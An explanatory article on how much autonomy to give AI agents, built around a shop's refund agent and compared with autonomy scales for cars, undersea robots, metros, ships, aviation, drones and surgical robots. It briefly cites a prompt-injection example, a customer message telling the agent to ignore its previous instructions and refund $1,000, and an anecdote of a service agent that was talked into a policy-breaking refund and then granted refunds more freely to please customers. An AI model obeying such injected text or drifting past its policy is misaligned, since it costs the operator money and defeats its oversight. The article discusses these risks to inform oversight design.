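# Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents and How Much Independence to Grant Them

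## What agent autonomy means and where the human stands

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Its autonomy is the extent to which it operates without human involvement. Some agents ask a person before every action, some act while a person watches, and some work through a whole task with nobody watching. Whoever deploys an agent has to choose one of these arrangements or a mix, and researchers and companies disagree about what should guide the choice.

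### How an agent works

A language model only produces text, and other software turns some of that text into actions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components of an agent: a model, the tools it can call, and written instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four: the model, the tools, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), and an environment (the product it runs in and the files, websites and systems it can reach).

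Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The software passes the model this message, the shop's instructions and a list of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a short structured request that names one tool and the details it needs, in this case the customer's order number. The software runs the lookup and adds the result, which includes the price and delivery date, to the model's input. The model then makes another call, perhaps for the returns policy, and then another for the refund. OpenAI calls this loop a run. It ends when the model replies without a tool call, or when an error or a cap on the number of turns stops it.

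The model only requests a refund from the shop, and the software issues it. A developer can add a rule, a second program or a person between the request and the payment. A permission prompt, which asks the user to approve one action before the agent takes it, appears at this point.

Ordinary automation can also move money without asking anyone. A returns system might refund every parcel that a warehouse scans within 30 days, but its designers wrote out each path it can take. An agent's model directs its own process and use of tools instead of following a path written in advance, and Anthropic treats this as the defining feature of agents. OpenAI excludes simple chatbots because their models do not control a workflow. It gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, since it involves exceptions and judgment that fixed rules handle badly. A shop might still want someone to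 check a refund before the money is sent, because the agent chooses its own steps.

### Autonomy, agency, capability and permission

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, not an automatic result of better models. They define it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Without changing the model, tools or environment, the developer can still decide how often the agent must stop and ask the user.

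Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention to act and carry it out, using "intention" loosely for whatever prompts an action so that the word can apply to software. They compare two agents to show how agency differs from autonomy. One has only a calculator but runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums without supervision. The other has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before it goes on. The first has more autonomy, and the second has more agency. The shop would lower its agent's agency by taking away the refund tool, and its autonomy by leaving the tool in place but requiring a signature for each refund.

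Capability and permission are separate from these. Capability is what an agent can do if allowed to try, and permission is what its owner lets it do. An agent may be able to negotiate with the shop's suppliers but have no permission to write to them. It may also have permission to change prices but be bad at it, which is worse. Installing a better model raises capability without changing permissions. Standard tests of capability are therefore a poor measure of autonomy. As Feng and colleagues point out, an agent can score well on all of them and still have a low level of autonomy because it must consult its user before each step.

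Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment that emerges from the model's behaviour, the user's style of oversight and the product's design. Feng and colleagues define a different quantity. If a shop builds an approval step and the employee on duty clicks "approve" without reading, the agent has little autonomy by design but a great deal in practice. Both quantities matter, and a claim about an agent's autonomy is hard to assess without knowing which one it concerns. The study also shows how closely autonomy and agency are tied. Anthropic describes Claude as limiting its own autonomy when it stops to ask a question although it could have carried on, but concedes in a footnote that stopping to ask is itself a form of agency.

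Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a human or another AI system. In the refund example, that is the customer. An agent could ask the customer ten questions and then pay the refund without anyone at the shop knowing. It would have involved its user a great deal, but nobody with authority over the shop's money would have taken part in the decision. Oversight depends on involving a person with the authority to refuse, which in this example means someone who works for the shop.

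### A refund agent with a person in, on and out of the loop

The shop's agent can read customer accounts, draft replies, issue refunds and edit prices. Products of this kind exist. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services announced additions to its customer-service software on 30 November 2026.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) defines three positions for the human. The paper is about software security, but its definitions apply easily to a shop.

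With a person in the loop, the agent prepares an action and carries it out only after somebody explicitly approves it. For a refund, an employee sees the order, the complaint and the proposed amount, and accepts or rejects the proposal. Ghanem adds that the employee should form a view before seeing what the machine recommends, a condition that few approval screens meet.

With a person on the loop, the agent acts by itself inside an operating envelope, which is the set of tools, data, spending and actions it is allowed. The person watches, can veto or halt the agent in real time, and checks a sample of its work afterwards. Ghanem limits the envelope to actions that have bounded consequences and that the organisation can reverse.

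When humans are out of the loop, the agent acts and people learn of it later or never. Ghanem calls this full autonomy. Feng and colleagues use "fully autonomous" more strictly, only for an agent that its user cannot control except with an emergency off-switch.

Ghanem thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are really about whether the speaker means in the loop or on the loop. The two differ greatly in cost. Suppose a shop's agent proposes 400 refunds a day, averaging $40 each, and eight of them (2%) are wrong. An employee who costs $20 an hour takes two minutes to check each refund and catches three out of four wrong ones. In the on-the-loop design, the employee checks a tenth of the refunds, and the shop holds payments until the evening so there is time to cancel them.

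| Position of the person | Staff time per day | Wrong refunds that go out | Staff cost plus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | 13 hours 20 minutes | 2 | $347 |
| On the loop | 1 hour 20 minutes | 7.4 on average | $323 |
| Out of the loop | None | 8 | $320 |

The totals are almost the same because each check costs about 67 cents of staff time and prevents an expected loss of 60 cents (2% × ¾ × $40). On an average day, the number of checks the shop makes hardly matters, so the case for a human depends on unusual days and refunds.

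One reason is the refund's size. If errors are as common among large refunds as among small ones, a check saves more than it costs, on average, once the refund exceeds about $44, because 2% × ¾ × $44 is roughly the 67 cents that the check costs. Checking is therefore clearly worthwhile for a $900 refund but not for a $12 one.

The other reason is that an agent may repeat the same error many times. Say the agent misreads a change in the returns policy and starts to approve 100 wrong refunds a day. The employee who samples 40 will check about ten of them and recognize seven or eight as wrong, which is enough to justify stopping the agent that evening. Without that check, the shop would lose $4,000 a day until someone noticed the loss in the accounts. A person on the loop is therefore good at catching patterns of error, despite being poor at catching single mistakes.

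Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes a similar case. A customer talked an autonomous service agent into a refund that broke company policy, then left a glowing public review. Although nobody had hacked the agent, it began granting refunds more freely to satisfy customers. This anecdote, from a company that advises others on deploying AI, does not show how often such drift happens, but it illustrates an error that no single refund would reveal.

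The table leaves out delays. A customer who writes at midnight, for example, waits until morning if an employee has to approve the refund. Two minutes per check may also be wrong for a given shop, but it is a plausible order of magnitude. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that the company's human advisers, using AI tools, close a whole case in about 2.5 minutes, down from seven. The shakiest assumption is that the employee still catches three in four errors at the four-hundredth refund of the day. People who approve long runs of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue, and Ghanem argues that approving every action at high volume catches less than checking a sample of a well-bounded agent's work. If that is right, the in-the-loop row overstates how many errors the employee catches.

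### One agent can have several positions at once

In practice, a developer sets an agent's level of autonomy separately for each action. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so an agent may be free to read a calendar but have to ask before sending anyone an invitation. OpenAI advises developers to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it reads or writes data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Ghanem argues that autonomy in security testing should also be decided for each action rather than for the tester as a whole, because attacking an isolated copy of a system and attacking the live system call for different levels of autonomy.

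One sensible arrangement would let the refund agent read accounts with employees out of the loop, because asking someone to approve every lookup would make the agent useless. An employee on the loop would skim its replies and could step in. Refunds above a threshold and all price edits would wait for approval. A misplaced decimal point in the price of a $400 coffee machine would be shown to every visitor to the site until somebody corrected it, and a shop that makes five price edits a day would need only ten minutes to approve them.

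L'Oréal already mixes positions in roughly this way. On its YSL Beauty and Kiehl's websites, according to PYMNTS, an agent verifies the shopper, fetches live tracking data and answers questions about order status with no human involved, while human advisers use AI tools on the cases they handle. The agent may use only wording that the company approved beforehand, so people still control its replies, but they do so in advance and for all replies at once.

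But sorting actions one by one can miss harmless actions that combine into a harmful one. Reading a customer's account changes nothing, but an agent that then writes to another customer can disclose the first customer's address, and a disclosure can't be undone. L'Oréal's verification step guards against this. Reading a customer's message can also lead to harm, because the message may contain a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the agent is supposed to process. OpenAI gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender.

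A person can also approve a whole plan instead of each action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Plan Mode shows the user the full plan, which the user can edit and approve before the agent carries it out. An agent may also bring in a person when no rule requires it, which is called deferral. For example, if a customer asks for a refund on a gift without a receipt and the policy does not cover the case, the agent can stop and hand the decision to an employee. Unlike an approval step, deferral works only if the agent recognises that it ought to ask.

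### What should set the limit

Some researchers favour numbered levels. Feng and colleagues, for example, grade agents on a single five-level scale according to the user's role, and propose certificates that would cap the level at which an agent may operate. Others find a single scale too coarse and describe agents along several dimensions. One such scheme, which Anthropic credits to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, uses autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Ghanem would set limits by task, with each action's ceiling depending mainly on how bad an error would be and whether anyone could reverse it. Another view is that an agent should earn independence through its record. OpenAI, for instance, recommends human oversight of large refunds until confidence in the agent's reliability has grown. Anthropic gives weight to the agent's own judgment and trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations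 rather than make assumptions. Mitchell and colleagues, whose position Anthropic also summarises, hold that risk rises with autonomy and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all.

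## Numbered levels of automation in control rooms and cars

Numbered levels are much older than AI agents. Scales for agents tend to borrow from two earlier schemes, a ten-level scale from 1978 for undersea robots and the six levels that carmakers use. Both describe how a person and a machine divide the work. The best argument for them is that someone who knows the level should know what the machine will do by itself and what they still have to do.

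### Ten levels for undersea robots

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, for tasks such as finding, handling and recovering objects. Nobody could yet build a robot that would do a one-off job on the sea floor by itself, and failures there were expensive. The realistic plan was to divide the work between a computer and an operator, so engineers needed a way to describe the arrangements between remote control and full independence.

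Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the ten levels in their now-familiar form in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table applies them to the shop's refund agent and the customer with the cracked kettle.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An employee reads the complaint and decides alone |
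| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The agent lists a refund, a part refund, a replacement and a refusal |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent lists a refund and a replacement |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent recommends a $40 refund, and the employee makes the payment |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The agent pays after the employee clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The agent pays this evening unless the employee cancels |
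| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent pays and sends the employee a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The agent pays, and the employee can ask what it did |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The agent pays and reports only the cases it considers unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent pays whatever the employee thinks |

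Up to Level 4, the computer does more of the choosing at each level, but a person still has to carry out the action. At Level 5, the computer carries out the action too. From Level 7 upwards, it acts without waiting for a person, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person is told afterwards.

The most important step is probably the one from Level 5 to Level 6, because it reverses what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the shop has its usual 400 refunds, eight of them wrong, on a day when the employee is ill and has no cover. At Level 5 no money goes out, and 392 customers with good claims have to wait. At Level 6 all 400 refunds go out that evening, including the eight wrong ones. A shop that asks for Level 5 prefers the delay to the wrong payments. In the terms of the previous section, the employee is in the loop at Level 5 and on the loop at Level 6. Level 7 is harder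 to place, since a notice after payment helps only if the shop can still get the money back.

### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels mostly cover choosing an action and carrying it out. But an employee's decision also depends on what they know about the case, which may also come from a computer. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

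The shop's agent acquires information when it looks up the order and reads the customer's message. It analyses that information when it compares the delivery date with the returns policy, selects an action when it decides on a $40 refund, and carries out the action when it calls the payment tool. A shop that wants an employee to approve large refunds would automate the first two stages almost completely, have the agent only suggest a refund at the selection stage, and let the payment run automatically once the employee approves it.

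Looking at the stages separately reveals a weakness that the ten-level scale does not show. Suppose the agent opens the wrong order, one for a $400 coffee machine, and proposes a $400 refund for the kettle. The employee sees only the agent's summary, which describes a coffee machine that arrived cracked and is still within the returns period. Everything on the screen is consistent, so even a careful employee approves it. A shop whose employees read the customer's message and open the order themselves would catch the mistake, yet both shops are at Level 5 on the ten-level scale.

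Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to use the model to decide what to automate and how far. Their main criterion is how a design affects the performance of the people who work with it. The reliability of the automation and the harm a bad outcome would cause are secondary criteria. This order makes sense if, as they argue, automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An employee who used to decide on refunds and now approves an agent's decisions spends the day checking the agent's reasoning, which is a different and possibly duller job.

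The model is less reliable for predicting what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with fellow researcher Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A shop could still use the four stages as a checklist when designing an approval screen.

### Six levels for cars

SAE International, an engineering organisation that writes vehicle standards, first issued its levels in January 2014. It adopted most of them from a 2013 report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a Level 5. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, J3016.

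SAE begins by defining the job. The "dynamic driving task" covers what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes decisions about where and when to travel. Five yes-or-no questions then place a feature on the scale:

- Does it control either the steering or the speed?
- Does it control both at once?
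- Does it also watch the road and respond to what happens there?
- Does it also provide the fallback, which is the response when something fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle?
- Does it work only in certain conditions, which SAE calls its operational design domain?

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who provides the fallback | Conditions |
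|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share it | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
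| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The person in the driver's seat has a different job in a Level 2 car than in a Level 3 car, even when the two cars drive down a motorway in exactly the same way. Suppose a lorry ahead drops a ladder. At Level 2, the driver has to notice it and react, with or without a warning. At Level 3, the car has to deal with it, and the person may be looking at something else. They only have to take over when the car prompts them to, or when something has obviously broken, such as the suspension. The car must keep driving for at least several seconds after the prompt.

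Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, explained the boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 in SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). She said a Level 3 car can't hand control back to the driver in the middle of an emergency, so it has to manage every situation in which seconds count. She classed General Motors' Super Cruise as Level 2, even though drivers can use it hands-free, because it does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong. A camera therefore watches the driver's face, and the system turns itself off if the driver stops paying attention.

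The step from Level 2 to Level 3 moves responsibility for watching the road from a person to a machine. SAE describes the roles it assigns as technical rather than legal, and lawmakers may or may not follow them.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 also moves responsibility for the fallback from the person to the car. After a failure, a Level 3 car might pull onto the shoulder by itself, but on a bridge with no shoulder it might need the person to take over. A Level 4 car must be able to reach, without help, what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash, so anyone inside is a passenger and can sleep.

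People's roles don't change between Levels 4 and 5. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's cars as the familiar example of Level 4. A passenger in a Level 5 car would have the same role as a passenger in a Waymo, but the car would work in more places, on any road and in any weather that a typical human driver could manage. It would still pull over in a white-out snowstorm.

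SAE acknowledges that it combined two separate matters, the person's role and the driving conditions, in one scale for simplicity. As a result, a higher level does not always mean a more capable machine. Driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed airport tracks for decades count as Level 4, but a Level 3 car that handles mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE therefore asks for both the level and the operational design domain of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4.

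Manufacturers assign the level according to what they designed the feature to do, and SAE holds that no set of tests could determine it conclusively. If the person in a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car is still Level 3 and that person is still responsible for taking over when needed. A Level 4 prototype is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. The levels therefore describe the autonomy a feature was designed to have, and Feng and colleagues treat the autonomy of agents the same way.

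The April 2021 edition is still SAE International's current one, but a revision is under way. SAE and ISO, the international standards body, jointly publish an equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. Work on a new version of that text began in August 2023, and its project entry lists it as a committee draft.

### What the levels have achieved

SAE says its levels clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers and standards bodies decide which systems a rule covers, provide a framework for technical requirements, and save time in conversation.

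The shared vocabulary is the easiest benefit to defend. Wendling told SAE International that J3016 is a convention that could have been different, but that its critics could not make their arguments without its language. She has a point, since a complaint about Level 3 only makes sense to people who know what Level 3 is. A tenth-anniversary report, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), also credits the standard with giving engineers common terms, and adds that later versions paid more attention to the human's role.

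*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use the levels of driving automation, drawing on media coverage, owners' manuals and a workshop with seven experts from universities, government and the car industry. Carmakers use the levels to set broad goals for new models and to advertise them, and policymakers use them to explain the technology to the public. When the details matter, engineers discuss individual features instead, and regulators write requirements for particular functions. The manuals that Kim and colleagues checked for Level 2 systems use brand names rather than levels. One workshop with seven people is thin evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect of a good shorthand, which is useful for introducing a subject but not for working out the details.

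The levels can also clarify who is doing what when a word like "driverless" does not. Wendling's example is a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. The car signals to an operations centre. If somebody there steers it past with a joystick, that person is driving remotely and the car is Level 3. If they send instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, they are only assisting and the car is Level 4. The passenger might not notice the difference, but an engineer designing the operations centre would need to know whether its staff must be able to drive remotely.

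This clarity depends on having no levels in between. The person either has to watch the road or doesn't, so Wendling insists that there is no such thing as "Level 2+". Yet Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, reports that carmakers are now concentrating on Level 2+ systems that mimic Level 3 performance. The plus sign suggests that the driver has less to do, even though their duties are exactly those of Level 2. Anyone with a copy of the standard can see that the label is misleading, but few car buyers have one. Kim and colleagues cite research which found that, before the first Level 3 car went on sale in Europe, 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

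Wendling answers complaints about public confusion by saying that J3016 is an engineering document and the public is not its main audience. That describes the text fairly but is an incomplete defence, because SAE's own guiding principles for J3016 include being useful to the media and in public discourse. The numbers probably cause some of the confusion. SAE states that they are only names for categories and imply no ranking, but people who see a scale from 0 to 5 naturally assume that 5 is best. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the numbers with descriptions such as "assisted driving" and "supervised automation". Even specialists can misapply the scale, as Kim and colleagues do when they place lane-keeping assistance at Level 1. SAE leaves it off the scale because it intervenes only for a moment at a time.

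The levels can be used in a rule to specify which systems it covers, but they contain no safety requirements. SAE warns against calling a feature unsafe merely because it relies on a person for the fallback and so is not Level 4.

### What carries over to software agents

SAE's questions about who watches the system while it works and who deals with the problem when it fails apply to almost any agent. Its practice of grading features instead of whole vehicles is also useful. One car may have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, just as the shop's agent may have different permissions for lookups, refunds and price edits. However, a car uses these features one after another, and its driver can know which is on. An agent may look up an account, write to the customer and request a payment within a few seconds, so its "current level" would change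 faster than anyone could follow.

The rest of the driving template is harder to apply to agents. SAE could list the parts of driving because driving is much the same task for everyone, but agents have no standard task. One handles refunds, another writes software, and neither job has an equivalent of steering. SAE also leaves the choice of destination to the user, whereas an agent is useful largely because it makes some choices of that kind. When the customer with the broken kettle asks for help, the agent decides whether to offer a refund or a replacement. A scale that covered only how well the agent carried out the refund would leave out the decision the shop cares about most.

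A carmaker can specify the conditions for a feature by road type, weather, light and speed, but an agent's surroundings consist of whatever its tools and incoming messages contain. A shop can still set an operating envelope for a refund agent. However, SAE expects Level 3 and 4 features to detect when they are about to leave their domain, and the refund agent may not detect that a cleverly written complaint has taken it outside the returns policy.

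The most serious gap seems to be the lack of an agreed safe stop for agents. A car parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on is in a fairly safe state that everyone recognizes. An agent that stops partway through a task can cause problems. If it stops after cutting 90 of 200 prices for a sale, the other 110 stay at the old price. If it pays a refund and stops before recording the payment, an employee may pay the same customer again. A safe stop might mean restoring all the old prices or, for a refund, holding the payment and putting the case in an employee's queue. Once an email has gone to the wrong customer, there may be no safe state to return to. To call an agent "Level 4" in SAE's sense, its developer would have to define a safe stop for each kind of action and show that the agent can reach it without help.

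Agents have more time than cars to hand a problem to a person. Level 3 is awkward on the road because a person who has been doing something else must take control of a moving vehicle within seconds. The shop's agent can set aside a difficult refund at midnight until an employee arrives at nine. The delay may annoy the customer, but it won't cause a crash. Deferring to a person could therefore work better in a shop than on a motorway, provided the agent detects that it is stuck.

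Sheridan and Verplank's scale transfers to AI agents more easily than SAE's J3016, because it needs only a proposed action and a person who might approve it. Approval is one of the main ways of controlling an agent, but J3016 has no equivalent, since no driver could approve each turn of the wheel. J3016 does cover in detail what happens when the machine breaks down, which Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels leave out. A shop could combine the two in a rule for large refunds. The agent might pay only after an employee approves, and if the payment system fails partway through, the agent does not try again and the employee on duty checks the account before anyone makes another payment.

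## Autonomy grades in rail, shipping, aviation, drones and surgery

Several other industries grade autonomy and use the grades for very different decisions. A metro line's grade determines whether staff must be on the train, but a surgical robot's level has no formal role when the US regulator decides whether to clear it for sale.

### Rail: who has to be on the train

UITP's *Automated metros*, a page from the international association for public transport, describes automation as a transfer of responsibility from the driver to the train control system. A line's "grade of automation", or GoA, depends on which basic functions each of them performs:

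- **GoA0:** The driver runs the train on sight, like a tram in street traffic.
- **GoA1:** The driver runs the train, and a protection system brakes if it breaks a speed limit or passes a stop signal.
- **GoA2:** The system drives from station to station. A driver in the cab looks after the doors, watches the track and takes over if necessary.
- **GoA3:** There is no driver, but an attendant on board handles the doors and emergencies.
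- **GoA4:** There are no staff on board.

An operator can tell from the grade how to staff its trains and what to build. A city that orders a GoA4 line needs another way to do everything an attendant would have done, such as helping passengers out of a stalled train.

Trains could run unattended long before cars could because a metro line removes most of what makes driving hard. The rails steer the train. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep other traffic out, and platform doors can keep passengers off the track. The signalling system detects where the other trains are. RailwayNews' *What is Automatic Train Operation* (2025) also describes two layers of automation. One system controls the throttle and brakes, and a separate protection system supervises it and enforces the safety limits, so a mistake by the driving software need not cause a crash. Stopping is usually safe too, since the protection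 system holds back the train behind.

By March 2018, 42 cities had a combined total of more than 1,000 km of fully automated metro (UITP, 2018). The total must be higher now, since Riyadh's 176 km network, first in Gulf News' *List* of the longest driverless metros in 2025, opened after that count.

Ordinary railways, which have level crossings and animals and people on the line, are further behind in automation. Gurnik, Matowicki and Novak (2026), who work for the Czech signalling company AŽD, describe preparations to demonstrate GoA3 and GoA4 on regional lines in 2026. Their project includes perception technology, which a train in a sealed tunnel can largely do without.

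### Shipping: from four degrees to separate functions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, drew up four degrees of autonomy. At Degree One, a crew runs the ship with some automated help. At Degree Two, the ship is controlled remotely with a crew still on board, and at Degree Three it is controlled remotely with no crew. At Degree Four, the ship's own system makes the decisions. The first three degrees depend on where the people are, but the fourth depends on who decides, so the scale has no obvious place for a ship that navigates itself across an ocean while a crew on board maintains the engines.

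In 2021, IMO had in mind a code that would suit all four degrees. The code it adopted in May 2026, published in full in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), does not use the degrees in its chapters on definitions and approval. Instead, anyone seeking approval for a ship must describe which functions are autonomous or remote, who supervises them, and whether those people are on board or ashore. The answers may change from one phase of a voyage to the next. The code also divides control into the same four stages as Parasuraman and colleagues, from acquiring information to acting on it.

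Every ship needs an operational envelope, which covers where it may sail, in what weather and traffic, and how people and software divide the work. A ship that loses one camera but can still navigate safely by radar is in a "degraded state" and can carry on. If it can no longer stay inside the envelope, it must enter a fallback state that its designers planned and tested. The code defines a ship as being in an unsafe state if it is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state. These definitions would be a useful model for the safe stop that AI agents still lack.

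A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode and must have the means to intervene. Crew and remote operators must always be ready to take over, and they must have enough time and information to understand the situation first. If a remote centre approved to control one ship adds a second, its operators' attention is divided, so under the code the authorities may need to review the approval. The shop could apply the same rule to an employee who already supervises one refund agent and is about to get another.

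The code has applied to cargo ships since 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory version would take effect on 1 January 2032. Few ships sail without a crew so far, although successful trials are becoming more common.

### Aviation: what evidence a developer must provide

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has four levels for AI (EASA, 2026). A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information without a link to a decision. At Level 1, AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. Software that suggests a diversion airport to a pilot would be at Level 1. If it also changed the aircraft's course while the pilot supervised, it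 would be at Level 2.

The levels help determine which guidance a developer has to follow. EASA's 2024 guidance covered Levels 1 and 2, and in June 2026 the agency published a draft that extends to Level 3, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. Binding rules will take longer. Its first proposal for them prepares for Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March and that a second proposal will adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA has applied its guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions.

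How much evidence EASA wants depends on the system's level, the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. A software tool may need no formal qualification if somebody independently checks everything it produces, but it does need qualification if people use its output unchecked in safety-related work. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong.

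### Drones and other unmanned vehicles: three scores

In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) summarise the work of a group of US government agencies and contractors that wanted a common way to describe drones, ground robots and unmanned boats. They explain that autonomy depends on more than the degree of human involvement. A washing machine, for example, runs a whole cycle without human help, yet few people would call it highly autonomous.

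ALFUS scores mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence separately, with reference points from 0 to 10. For human independence, 0 is remote control. At around 4, a person approves decisions and interacts with the machine 36% to 65% of the time. At around 7, the person sets strategic goals and interacts with it 6% to 35% of the time. At 10, interaction time approaches zero.

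A shop might have one agent that refunds any parcel returned within 30 days and another that negotiates compensation by email with customers who may be lying. If both work unsupervised, they have the same human independence, but the second has a harder mission and a far less predictable environment.

The group considered merging the three scores into one but generally agreed that this would oversimplify. Huang and colleagues list three designs whose scores for mission, environment and independence are 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. Each design's scores add up to 15, but someone who needs a robot for a hard mission could not use the design that scores 2 for mission.

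Averaging also causes problems within each score. A robot that perceives its surroundings badly cannot carry out sophisticated tactics, however well it plans them, so Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower of its perception and planning marks in such cases. They had not settled how to weight the marks. In a worked example, a subtask gets 6 and 8 on two measures weighted 1 and 1.2, and half the weighted sum gives 7.8. By that formula, a subtask with 10 on both measures would score 11.

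ALFUS is mainly meant to help buyers specify what they need and test whether a machine provides it. Huang and colleagues propose that risk grows with the gap between what a mission demands and what the machine can do. This sensible idea explains why a high score for independence can be good or bad. By 2007, standards for unmanned vehicles and a programme for testing search-and-rescue robots already used the group's vocabulary.

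### Surgery: levels without a decision attached

Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels for medical robots, by analogy with those for cars. At Level 0 the robot has no autonomy, and at Level 1 it assists while the surgeon stays in control. At Level 2 it carries out a specific task that the surgeon starts. At Level 3 it also proposes strategies, and the surgeon selects or approves one. A Level 4 robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and a Level 5 robot performs a whole operation without a human.

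In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied a similar scale, starting at Level 1, to the 49 surgical robots they found in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to 2023. They rated 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The three at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

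The FDA puts all 49 devices in the same moderate-risk class. It cleared 44 of them by a route that requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency prefers to call them "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, the surgeon directly and continuously controls them. That description fits the bone-milling robot poorly, since it cuts while the surgeon watches.

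Robots at higher levels tended to come with more evidence. All three Level 3 robots came with clinical test data, as did three of the four at Level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at Level 1 did. With so few robots above Level 1, the difference could easily reflect the particular procedures rather than the levels. Lee and colleagues caution that risk depends on the procedure. A Level 3 robot that harvests hair follicles may well be less dangerous than a Level 1 robot that operates inside the chest.

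### Where one number is enough

| Scheme | Number of grades | What separates them | Who provides the fallback | How far deployment has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail grades of automation | 5 (GoA0–4) | Which functions staff perform | The driver up to GoA2, an attendant at GoA3, and the system with staff elsewhere at GoA4 | More than 1,000 km of GoA4 metro by 2018; demonstrations on regional lines |
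| IMO degrees | 4 | Where the crew is and who decides | Not part of the degrees; under the 2026 code, a planned fallback state, with people ready to take over | Few crewless ships, but more trials |
| EASA AI levels | 4 (0–3) | How much the AI decides and does | A person up to Level 2; still under discussion for Level 3 | Proposed rules for Levels 1 and 2; draft guidance for Level 3 |
| ALFUS | 11 points (0–10) on each of three scales | Mission, environment and human independence | Depends on the machine | A tool for specifying and testing machines; standards use its terms |
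| Surgical levels | 6 (0–5) | How much the robot plans and does | The surgeon up to Level 4 | 42 US-cleared robots at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 |

Grades are most useful in rail, probably because, in ALFUS's terms, two metro lines have much the same mission and environment. The main thing left to grade is human independence, which one number can capture. Ships, aircraft systems and surgical robots vary much more. IMO and EASA both ended up asking for a description of what the system does, under what conditions, and what happens when it fails. SAE similarly asks for a car's operational design domain as well as its level.

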